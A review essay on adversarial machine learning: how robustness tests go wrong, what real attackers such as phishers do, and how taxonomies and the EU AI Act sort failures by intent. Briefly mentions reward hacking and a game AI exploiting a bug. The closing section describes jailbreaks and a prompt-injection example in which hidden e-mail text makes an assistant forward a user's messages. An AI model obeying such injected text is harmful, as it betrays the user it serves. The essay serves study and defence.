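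Finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers therefore use searches that may miss the worst change. If a search fools a model on 30% of pictures, the true figure is at least 30% but could be far higher, so a weak search makes a defence look strong. Three papers, two by Carlini and Wagner and one they wrote with Anish Athalye, showed that 18 published defences in total were less robust than reported.

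### When a stronger attacker does worse

Some papers reported a hardness inversion, meaning higher accuracy against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Suppose Bob can make every change that Alice can, and some others. If a test reports 40% accuracy against Alice and 60% against Bob, the figure for Bob is too high. Bob could copy Alice's changes, so the true accuracy against him is at most 40%, and the test missed errors on at least 20% of the pictures.

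Gilmer and colleagues also found a model that appeared to do better against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer than against one who needs a particular wrong answer. The first attacker succeeds whenever the second does, so the model can't actually have been more robust against the first.

Gradient masking is a common reason why an attacker who can use a model's gradient misses errors that a supposedly weaker attacker finds. A defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by making it almost zero, without removing the errors near the original image. An attack that follows the gradient then stalls, but somebody who prepares images on a different model doesn't need the defended model's gradient and may still find those errors.

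*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several checks based on this reasoning. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and attacks should succeed more often when larger changes are allowed. With very large changes, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. Random noise should succeed less often than an attack with full access to the model. Testers should also compare attacks picture by picture, because an average can hide pictures on which only the weaker attack succeeded.

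A failed check shows that something is wrong with the test, but passing every check doesn't show that the defence works, because all the attacks may have missed the same errors.

### Four crimes with easier methods

Where papers did mention a real scenario, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a criminal would choose a small perturbation over other methods. They pointed out that a criminal could knock over a stop sign instead, and they found easier methods in four other scenarios.

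**Malware.** At least two papers proposed defenses for malware classifiers against attackers who change only a few of the features that the classifier extracts from a file. But virus writers don't start from a random malicious file in the defender's collection, and they have no reason to limit the number of features they change. Some already write "polymorphic" viruses, which encrypt their harmful code and vary the routine that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues still think an imperfect classifier could be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter, or if it helps send suspicious files to the right experts.

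**Face recognition.** Sharif and colleagues designed patterned glasses that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. In their scenario, an intruder wears them to pass a checkpoint as someone allowed to enter. If a guard is present, he may compare her face with the picture the system returns, in which case the glasses won't help. She would do better with a high-quality prosthetic disguise that also fools the guard. If the guard doesn't compare the faces, she only has to avoid looking suspicious, and she can do that in many ways besides making a small change to her appearance.

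Mikhailov and Trusov suggested that a driver could alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver has some reason to keep the change subtle, since police who stop the car for something else might notice it. But if the camera reads the wrong number, whoever gets the ticket can challenge it, and a person will then look at the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues think the driver would prefer to make the plate unreadable to people too, with a retractable cover, fake mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose the photograph. They cite only a product website for the spray, so it may not work.

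Papernot and colleagues suggested altering a cheque so that a cash machine's neural network reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who examined the cheque would see the mismatch, and the bank would reverse the payment. Traditional forgery may suit an attacker better because the amount on the paper matches the amount paid.

In the last three scenarios, a person may check the model's answer, so the criminal gains by fooling the person too. This argument is weaker where nobody checks, such as at an unstaffed gate. It also concerns what a sensible criminal would do, and Gilmer and colleagues had little evidence of what criminals actually did.

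### Reasons to study small perturbations anyway

Goodfellow also told his 2018 audience that the norm-ball game was not a current, applied security problem. He valued it for basic research because anyone can check whether a defence has won, and defenders have found it extremely hard to win. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked pictures. In a footnote to the rules paper, Goodfellow adds that research on small perturbations may later help with more realistic kinds of security.

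In 2019 Catherine Olsson, who had helped to announce the bird-or-bicycle contest, distinguished between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat model. The altered panda image is clearly an example of an unsolved research problem, because researchers don't know how to build an accurate classifier that never makes such mistakes. That doesn't mean anyone will use such images to commit a crime. She thought machine-learning experts usually understood this difference but people in the media and policy often missed it.

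In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini says that an attacker altering a picture of a cat so that a model classifies it as guacamole is "not a real threat". But he says it points to a fundamental problem, because the same weakness makes it easy to cause failures in settings that matter.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Carlini and Goodfellow wrote with seven others, lists three common reasons to study defences:

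1. **To stop an attacker.** The examples include spam, malware and advertisements that somebody wants to get past an ad-blocker. A footnote concedes that the road-sign attack may matter little in practice, because few people would profit from harming self-driving cars.
2. **To find rare failures.** If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A search for the worst case may find it much sooner. If a determined search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance won't produce a failure either.
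3. **To compare models with people.** A model may match human accuracy on ordinary pictures, yet small changes that barely affect people can reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing.

Only the first reason requires a plausible attacker. A car maker could learn about rare failures by testing with perturbations that no criminal would use, but it should describe these tests as safety tests and not claim to have stopped an attack.

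The paper also argues that a model that fails under small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic rules. This follows if the attacker can make the same small changes, as a pirate who controls every pixel of a video can, but not if the attacker can only hold up an object in front of a camera. Evtimov and colleagues, who had studied deployed systems from the inside, wrote in 2020 that most of the relevant attackers couldn't make small, precise changes to a model's input and weren't restricted to small changes anyway.

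In 2019, Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued that researchers should stop concentrating on small perturbations and test models on many kinds of change, including fog, blur and low contrast. They said adversarial training does not make models robust in general, since it helps with some of these changes and hurts with others. They called for harder and more varied test sets, and expected attackers to keep finding errors as long as models fail on ordinary changes.

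This wider meaning of robustness doesn't require an attacker, and testing a model on foggy pictures won't show whether a pirate can get a boxing match past a detector. But attackers also blur and crop pictures, so a model that stays accurate under ordinary changes may be harder to attack in these simple ways.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

By 2022, researchers had better evidence about real attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) combined three industry case studies with a review of academic papers. The research team included employees of Meta and the security company Norton.

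In one case study, researchers looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. For the 40 most frequently imitated domains, it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. They then examined how each might have confused the detector.

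| Technique | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Some pages used more than one technique. None of the techniques requires knowledge of machine learning, and phishers had used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attackers probably did not compute gradients.

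The method could easily have missed attackers who computed perturbations. The researchers judged the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find changes that people can't see. They also looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so the sample would have excluded any phishing page with a perturbation that made the detector confidently accept it. The study therefore shows that attackers used simple techniques, but not how rare sophisticated ones were.

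Apruzzese and colleagues admit that it is extremely difficult to prove whether a page is a "true adversarial example" or the result of educated guessing. They write that one would have to ask the attacker to be certain. They distinguish pages made with gradients from pages made without them, but the 2017 definition doesn't mention gradients. If a phisher blurred a logo to fool the detector, the page is an adversarial example under that definition.

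The phisher's purpose is harder to establish. A blurred logo may be an attempt to evade software or just a bad copy, and a logo may be missing because the phisher was lazy. All these phishers wanted to deceive people, but some may never have thought about a detector. The pages that fooled the detector by accident were ordinary errors under the 2017 definition, even though criminals made them.

### A spam filter with four layers

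Another case study describes how Facebook stops spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers of defence:

1. **Automation.** The system looks for scripts and bots, which also stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.
2. **Access.** It looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. **Activity.** It looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as posting unusually fast.
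4. **Application.** It checks the content itself, for example with a neural network that detects nudity.

Papers on evasion usually study only something like the last layer, and assume that the attacker can see its output. On Facebook, blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them. The system may delete the post, ban the account, ask for a CAPTCHA or do nothing for a while, and it may respond differently to the same post another time. This makes it hard to learn from failed attempts. This description comes from people with inside knowledge of the system, but it includes no figures on how often spammers get through.

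Evtimov and colleagues found that extra components can also create weaknesses. In the deployed systems they examined, the problem was often the ordinary code that combined the answers of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model received data it wasn't built to handle, and its errors could reveal information about the system. Making each model more accurate didn't fix this. They judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than computed adversarial examples and just as hard to stop, though they too gave no counts.

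They also tried physical objects designed to fool vision systems. On video, the model's answer varied from one frame to the next, sometimes close to what the attacker wanted and sometimes far from it. A system could treat these rapid changes as a sign of attack. The standard rules prescribe tests on single photographs, which wouldn't show the changes.

### The cost of an attack

The third case study used data from a 2021 contest in which participants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

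| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | not stated |

The contest ranked successful teams by their number of queries, which research papers often use to measure the resources an attack takes. The team in second place used 343. But the winners were two security scientists who finished on the last day, while the team in third place was one person who finished a month earlier. The fourth team probably automated its queries and needed little human effort. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. Even so, a criminal who pays for labour but can send queries for free might prefer the third or fourth team's method.

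Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to estimate what the attacker would spend and gain, and what the defender would pay to stop the attack. Gilmer and colleagues had asked whether an easier attack existed, but their taxonomy has no separate entry for the cost of an attack.

### What security papers assumed from 2019 to 2021

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Some of their counts suggest that researchers had changed little since the 2018 proposal:

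- 89% studied only neural networks.
- 63% used image data, while 5% used malware, phishing or network intrusion.
- 20% ran experiments on real machine-learning systems.
- 27% didn't mention economics at all.

The conferences differ from the venues where many of the earlier defence papers appeared, so the two surveys can't measure a trend. The review also found improvements. More of the attack papers limited what the attacker knew or how many queries she could send, and some considered attackers who succeed even when the model is right. In one example, an attacker projected a flat image of a person onto a road, and a self-driving car stopped. Its makers had designed it to give priority to anything shaped like a human, so it behaved as intended.

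Papers that did describe the attacker's knowledge often used terms inconsistently. Shan and colleagues called an attacker "white box" if she knew everything about the model except its training data. Hui and colleagues called nearly the same attacker "gray box". Other papers gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but didn't mention the software that prepares its inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the "box" terms and listing what the attacker knows about each component.

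Researchers still use the standard rules to compare defences, including on RobustBench, the leaderboard used in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. These scores are useful for ranking models, but a company that wants to catch phishing pages would learn little from them about how well a model handles cropped logos.

### Generous assumptions about attackers

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers had become too lenient with attacks and too strict with defences. An attack paper could assume that the attacker had full access to a model without explaining how she got it. A defence had to protect the model against every future attack, with no help from the rest of the system. All 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing attacks and defences, either modified the model or filtered its inputs.

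Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about hospital records. A nurse or doctor wants to open a patient's file without alerting a program that looks for unusual requests, so she makes other requests as cover. The paper assumes she has full access to the detection program. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that access, and point out that someone in the IT department who had it could bypass the program altogether.

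They also doubt that she could know enough about other people's requests. In the paper's more modest version, she knew 30% of the week's log, or about 24,700 requests. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see about 140 in a seven-day week. The comparison is rough because she might also see some of her colleagues' requests, but she would have to see many thousands of them to reach 24,700.

Eykholt and colleagues then examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. In three of them, the attackers were researchers:

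- Researchers found source code and passwords that the face recognition company Clearview AI had accidentally left public. A criminal could have used them to download information about its models.
- Others noticed that the e-mail security company Proofpoint included its spam model's scores in message headers. They collected enough scores to train a copy and used the copy to design messages that got past the original.
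- A team at Kaspersky attacked its own company's malware detector, again by training a copy on its answers.

The fourth case involved actual criminals. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to make lifelike images of people. They fed the images into a face recognition system through a phone they had modified to bypass its camera, and used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. The system apparently let them try as often as they liked.

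Four cases are too few to show what attackers usually do, and three of them show only what attackers could do. But each case involved leaked information or unlimited queries, and a company can often prevent both without changing its model.

Eykholt and colleagues tested one such measure by attacking a small image classifier 100 times with each of two methods. Both methods succeeded every time when queries were not monitored. With an adversarially trained model and a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, the method that follows gradients succeeded 7 times and the one that uses only the model's answers succeeded 13 times. An attacker could avoid detection almost completely by sending harmless pictures between the suspicious ones, but needed more than 35 rounds of harmless pictures each time.

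The result for gradients is less useful than it looks, because an attacker who knows the whole model can prepare the picture on her own copy and send it once. The experiment is more relevant to attackers who can only learn about the model by querying it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* is stricter about what attackers may know. It tells testers to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and allows the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't discover it through queries. The length of the detector's memory, 50 queries, is easy to replace because an operator can change the number in a moment. But attackers may be able to discover it, because somebody with a few disposable accounts could find out how many harmless pictures are enough.

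The appropriate assumption depends on what the tester wants to claim. A company with a limited budget has good reason to start with the blurred logos that already get past its detector. A researcher who claims that a published defence will keep working has to allow for attackers who have read the paper.

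## Taxonomies, standards and laws that sort failures by intent

A model that misreads a damaged road sign computes the same wrong answer however the sign was damaged, so the engineer who repairs the model can often ignore the cause. The institutions that deal with the failure afterwards usually need to know it. A security team that suspects an attack has to preserve evidence and look for the attacker's other attempts. A safety engineer has to estimate how often ordinary wear will cause the same error. An insurer may have sold separate policies for accidents and cyberattacks, and has to work out which one pays. A court may have to decide whether to punish somebody.

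Knowing the intent also helps predict whether a failure will be repeated. Unlike a storm, an attacker who finds a strip of tape that makes a car's model misread a road sign can deliberately put the same tape on fifty signs in one night. Once the car maker has trained the model to read signs correctly despite the first strip, the attacker can look for another that works.

### The Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy

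*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard, catalogues failures for engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an active adversary causes for her own ends, and six unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the catalogue led Microsoft to require its engineers to work from a threat model before deploying a machine-learning system, and gave its incident responders a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities. Lawyers and developers had tended to think of machine-learning failures as traditional software attacks, such as data theft, and the catalogue was meant to show them the differences.

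Two of the intentional failures cover adversarial examples. In a perturbation attack, an attacker modifies an input to get a desired answer, for instance by adding noise to a normal X-ray so that the model calls it abnormal. The second entry covers physical objects, such as patterned glasses that fool face recognition. This entry defines an adversarial example as an input that a malicious entity sends "with the sole aim of misleading the machine learning system", which is stricter than OpenAI's 2017 definition. A protester who wears a scarf both to keep warm and to hide from cameras would not meet it, because she has more than one aim and may not be malicious.

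For each of the eleven attacks, the catalogue also records whether the attacker violates the traditional technical idea of authorised access. She does not violate it in seven of them, including both kinds of adversarial example. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that she sends her altered image the same way a legitimate user sends an ordinary one.

In many conventional break-ins, investigators can point to a stolen password or a bypassed login. The access records for an adversarial example may contain no such evidence. In such cases, the sender's purpose is the main difference between an attack and normal use, so intent matters more legally, but the records provide less evidence of it.

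### Accidents that are called adversarial

One of the six unintentional failures is "natural adversarial examples", which Siva Kumar and colleagues describe as inputs that the system misrecognises without any perturbation by an attacker. In their description, someone finds these inputs by "hard negative mining", which means searching for examples that a model gets wrong. They cite the rules paper by Gilmer and colleagues, in which an attacker does the searching.

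This entry fits neither of the catalogue's two definitions well. Misrecognising a photograph isn't a formally correct outcome. There may or may not be an adversary behind it, since anybody who finds such a photograph can send it on purpose. The entry's own scenario mentions confusing the system by relaying the example to it, which implies that somebody relays it.

This entry differs from a perturbation attack in that nobody altered the input, but someone may still have wanted the error. In the test set attack, for example, the attacker wants the error but alters nothing. The attack therefore fits both the catalogue's definition of intentional failure, which would put it in the first list, and the description of natural adversarial examples, which would put it in the second.

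Reward hacking, such as exploiting errors in a reward model, fits the second list better because the outcome can be formally correct by the stated measure and no person is trying to subvert anything.

Two years later the phrase appeared in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a guide that grew out of the work of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The guide attributes intentional failures to "malicious actors explicitly attacking" a system and, citing the 2019 catalogue, lists natural adversarial examples among unintentional failures. This appears to conflict with the 2017 definition, which requires intent.

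The confusion could matter to the agencies that the guide addresses. Suppose an army uses a model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and its opponent discovers that the model misses lorries parked beside greenhouses and starts parking there. Nobody has altered a picture, so the security team may leave the problem to the people who handle unintentional failures. Those people may test the model on a representative sample of photographs, in which lorries beside greenhouses are rare. Neither team would then have tested how the model performs when an opponent exploits its ordinary errors.

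Horvitz and colleagues advise agencies to address both kinds of failure and to keep refining their threat models. An agency that followed all their advice might well catch this, but the labels make it easier to miss.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids part of this problem by classifying only attacks. Users of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, assume there is an attacker and don't have to infer one from an input. The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they take place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These criteria are close to the rules that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state.

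NIST treats adversarial examples as the means of an evasion attack, and describes them much as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, as test inputs whose classification an attacker can change with a minimal perturbation. An opponent who parks a lorry beside a greenhouse fits the structure of NIST's taxonomy, because she has a goal, some knowledge of the model and a way to act on it. But the description of adversarial examples is too narrow to include the input she creates.

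### Errors and attacks in Article 15

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, writes a similar division into law. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers, roughly the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names, must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

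The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Paragraph 4 concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur within the system or its environment, particularly because the system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", termed "adversarial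 examples or model evasion".

This wording is nearly the same as OpenAI's from 2017. It drops "intentionally", though "designed" and "attempts" still imply a purpose, and it replaces "an attacker" with "unauthorised third parties", which may cover fewer people. For example, a doctor who is authorised to use a diagnostic system might alter a scan to support a false insurance claim. She would be attacking the model, but it is doubtful whether she is an unauthorised third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the duty as covering deliberate subversion by "users or third parties", which would include her, but paragraph 5 doesn't mention users.

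The two paragraphs also set different standards, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors but "resilient" to attacks. An earlier version of the article, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), used "shall be resilient" for errors too, so lawmakers added the qualification later. A provider could read it as excusing errors that nobody could reasonably prevent, while a regulator could read it as requiring the most resilience anyone can achieve. Paragraph 5 qualifies its own standard by requiring technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the two standards may be similar in practice.

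In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the paragraphs as distinguishing robustness, which protects against unintentional causes, from cybersecurity, which protects against intentional actions. They think the Act "artificially splits" an existing concept in EU law, because the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 treats both accidental and deliberate threats as cybersecurity matters.

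The split could complicate certification. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. The Cybersecurity Act includes both accidents and attacks, so a certifier might have tested for them together. If Nolte and colleagues are right, the provider could rely on the certificate for attacks but would still have to show separately that the system copes with accidents.

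### What "robustness" covers

Most technical writers don't use "robustness" the way Nolte and colleagues read the Act. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides it into adversarial robustness, which concerns intentional manipulation of inputs, and natural robustness, which concerns changes that arise spontaneously where the system operates. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) makes the same division, between "deliberate attempts" and "naturally occurring changes", so both papers treat resistance to attacks as part of robustness.

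Legal and policy writers also differ among themselves. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attacks as separate sources of risk, in line with Nolte and colleagues. *Regulating AI Agents* uses "robustness" in its discussion of Article 15 to mean resistance to deliberate subversion, which Nolte and colleagues would call cybersecurity.

A provider who assumes that "robustness" means the same in the Act as in machine learning could file the wrong evidence. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, high robust accuracy on RobustBench is evidence for the cybersecurity requirement but is little evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, which would have to be tested with fog, dirt or worn-out sensors.

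Harmonised standards should eventually settle much of this, because a system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for separate specifications on robustness and on cybersecurity, originally by April 2025. Late that year, Tamponi and colleagues wrote that the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a generic overview of methods for neural networks.

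That document describes robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances, which would include an attack. Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists adversarial data as a possible threat alongside unseen data, invalid data and environmental conditions. Unlike the Act, neither description separates attacks from other causes of failure.

Tamponi and colleagues want providers to specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. They also want separate standards for different fields. They say protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Their proposal resembles the demand for a threat model, but it also covers accidents.

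### A strip of tape on a road sign

Suppose a strip of black tape on a speed limit sign makes a car's sign reader report 80 instead of 30. A bored teenager might have put the tape there without thinking about cars. Or a man might have tested strips of tape with the sign reader in his own car of the same model, found one that worked, and stuck it on the sign to make other cars speed up. The tape is in the same place in both cases, so the camera records the same image.

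The Act leaves cars mainly to EU vehicle-approval law, whose new rules must take into account requirements like those in Article 15. If Article 15 applied directly to the sign reader, its two paragraphs would divide the cases as follows.

| | Teenager | Man who tested the tape |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4, errors and inconsistencies in the environment | 5, attempts by unauthorised third parties |
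| Standard | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions that suit the risks |
| Evidence of purpose | Other graffiti nearby; no interest in the sign reader | Trial runs, messages, the same strip on other signs |
| First repair | Read taped signs correctly, or slow down when unsure | The same |
| Further test | Other common kinds of damage | New strips chosen to defeat the repair |

For Article 15, the relevant intent has to be directed at the system, so the teenager's case calls for a more careful reading of "unintentional". He put the tape up on purpose and may have meant to damage the sign, but he didn't try to alter the sign reader's output or design the tape to cause a model to make a mistake.

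The man fits paragraph 5, but paragraph 4 might also apply to him. A taped sign is an inconsistency in the car's environment whoever taped it, and the wording of paragraph 4 doesn't exclude inconsistencies that somebody caused to fool the system. Nolte and colleagues' division by cause is the more natural reading of the two paragraphs together, but letting them overlap is more practical because nobody has to identify who taped the sign before asking whether the sign reader handled the tape as well as it should have.

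Investigators would find most of the evidence of purpose outside the model. The man's car might have logged a dozen slow passes by a taped practice sign. He might have written to a friend about the plan, or bragged about it afterwards. If the strip was in an odd position that fooled the model far more reliably than other positions did, that would suggest somebody had searched for it. A plain strip across the middle would be weak evidence either way, since the simplest attack might use one.

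The same strip on several signs is more suggestive, though less so than it may seem. Suppose one case of taped signs in a thousand is an attack, attackers tape three signs in a row half the time, and vandals do so 1% of the time. Given three taped signs in a row, the probability of an attack is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 5\%$$

The pattern has made an attack almost fifty times as likely, and vandalism is still by far the better guess.

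The provider's records can help with some of this. Horvitz and colleagues recommend that agencies log how AI systems operate and who uses them, and that the systems support forensic analysis when a criminal investigation requires it. They also warn that an adversary might use those records to learn how the system works. For the taped sign, logs could show what each car reported and whether one car had passed the sign repeatedly, but not what its driver intended.

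Much of this investigation may not affect the provider. Article 15 covers how a company designs and develops a system, and the company has to comply before anybody knows who will tape which sign. A regulator would look mainly at the risk analysis and the test results. If the company had never tested the reader on partly covered signs, it would have trouble under both paragraphs. If it had tested ordinary damage thoroughly but never let a tester search for the worst position of the tape, it would have trouble under paragraph 5, even if the teenager was the only person who had ever taped a sign.

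The man's purpose matters far more in a case against him. It also affects what the engineers do after the first repair. They can train the sign reader on taped signs, compare its answer with the speed limit on a map, and make the car ignore a jump from 30 to 80 on a residential street. Paragraph 4 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which would help in both versions. It also calls for organisational measures, which might include an agreement with the road authority to report and clean damaged signs quickly.

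If the teenager caused the failure, the engineers can test the repair on a collection of damaged signs. If the man caused it, they have to assume that he or an imitator will study the repaired system, so a tester should know about the repair and try to get round it. The map check would be a good defence against either person, because tape on a sign doesn't change the map.

### Counting malicious incidents

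Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found "some degree of malicious intent" in 8 of them (just under 9%). They concluded that, if the examples were representative, most AI incidents happen by accident.

The eight make a mixed group:

- In three, social media users or creators manipulated AI into showing inappropriate content or made bots produce hate speech.
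- Two were hacking incidents, one involving fake biometrics and the other a theft of cryptocurrency.
- One was the use of AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official.
- In the last two, Williams and Yampolskiy treated the AI itself as the malicious agent. A video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and bots built to edit Wikipedia kept undoing one another's edits.

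Without the last two, the count falls to 6 in 92, or 6.5%. The fake video is malicious, but it was aimed at viewers, and no model had to make a mistake. At most four of the eight look like attempts to make a model misbehave through its inputs, and only the fake biometrics clearly resemble the adversarial examples in research papers.

The other 84 incidents weren't necessarily accidents. Two years earlier, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) had sorted failures by four levels of human intent. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have, intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if somebody meant to do harm. An incident without malice could belong to any of the first three. To a court or an insurer, whether a failure was negligent may matter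 as much as whether it was malicious.

The database also contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A spammer whose messages get through every day has no reason to report them, and the filter's operator may not know about them. Attacks may therefore be underrepresented, although journalists may find them more interesting than routine malfunctions and so cover more of them. The 2021 figure comes from a small early collection and can't be used as the current rate of attacks.

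Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge an "unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in their coding of intent, and other papers treat some of their examples differently. They coded the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and turned racist within hours, as accidental. Siva Kumar and colleagues list Tay as an example of a poisoning attack, which is an intentional failure. Williams and Yampolskiy probably also count Tay as malicious, since their malicious cases include bots that users caused to produce hate speech, though they don't name it. Scott and Yampolskiy used the quarrelling Wikipedia bots to illustrate that AI was still immature, but Williams and Yampolskiy later counted the same bots as malicious.

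Some of this disagreement seems to be about whose intent to record. Microsoft didn't want Tay to be racist, but some of the users who taught it to be offensive did. Both codes can be correct if "accidental" refers to Microsoft's intent and "intentional" refers to that of those users.

The same question arises for Tom White, an artist who makes abstract pictures that social media filters flag as nudity. Scott and Yampolskiy coded this case as accidental. If White makes the pictures to get that reaction, they are adversarial examples under the 2017 definition. But the filters' operators didn't intend to block inoffensive art. People also fooled an image recogniser on purpose when they showed a Domino's Pizza app fake pictures of pizza to collect loyalty points, and Scott and Yampolskiy coded that case as malicious.

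Scott and Yampolskiy coded the "flash crash" of May 2010 as both accidental and malicious. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% within 36 minutes. Trading programs were unprepared for large, strategically placed trades, which Scott and Yampolskiy attribute to malice. Using both codes preserves more information than using either alone.

An incident collection could also record separately what each party did, what each seems to have wanted, and how good the evidence is. The four levels have no code for "unknown", so a coder who finds a taped sign and no culprit has to guess. If most coders guess "accidental", the collection will undercount attacks, and readers won't be able to tell from the totals by how much.

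## Language models: when neither the task nor the attacker is clear

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, takes in text and writes more text. Unlike an image classifier, it has no single task, and many of its tasks, such as summarising a report, have no single correct answer. The output that most worries developers may contain no error, such as a clear explanation of how to make a poison, which is dangerous because it is accurate.

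### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something that its developer's policy forbids. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to summarise her unread e-mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward her other messages to a stranger. If the assistant forwards them, the injection has worked, although the stranger never had access to the assistant.

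Neither attack fully fits the four conditions in OpenAI's 2017 definition.

| Condition | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| There is an input | Yes, though it may be a long conversation | Yes, but the attacker supplies only part of it |
| There is an attacker | The user, who may be a paying customer | Whoever wrote the inserted text; the user is often the victim |
| The attacker designed the input | Not always, since a plain question may be enough | Usually |
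| The aim is a mistake | Only by the developer's standard | Yes, by the user's standard |

The researchers who altered the panda image wanted a wrong answer, but a poisoner who asks for a recipe needs a correct one. If the model invents a recipe that doesn't work, the attack has failed and the model has done what the developer would prefer. Prompt injection fits the definition better, because a tester can check whether the assistant sent messages when the user asked only for a summary.

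It can still be hard to say who the attacker is. In one scenario in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, a company adds an instruction to a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses an LLM to improve his résumé, which sets off the company's check. OWASP calls this "unintentional injection". The applicant didn't intend it, but the company wrote the instruction on purpose to change what his model would produce. The company is an attacker if an attacker is anyone who wants a model to do something its user doesn't want.

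### Older and newer problems

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial problems involving language models are less clearly defined than the older ones about classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had both helped to break many earlier defences. A revised version, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), makes the same argument under a blunter title.

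| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A wrong label | "Harmful" or forbidden text |
| Limit on the input | For example, 8/255 per pixel | Almost always none |
| Strongest attacker | Can read the model's parameters | Can also retrain the model or remove parts of it |
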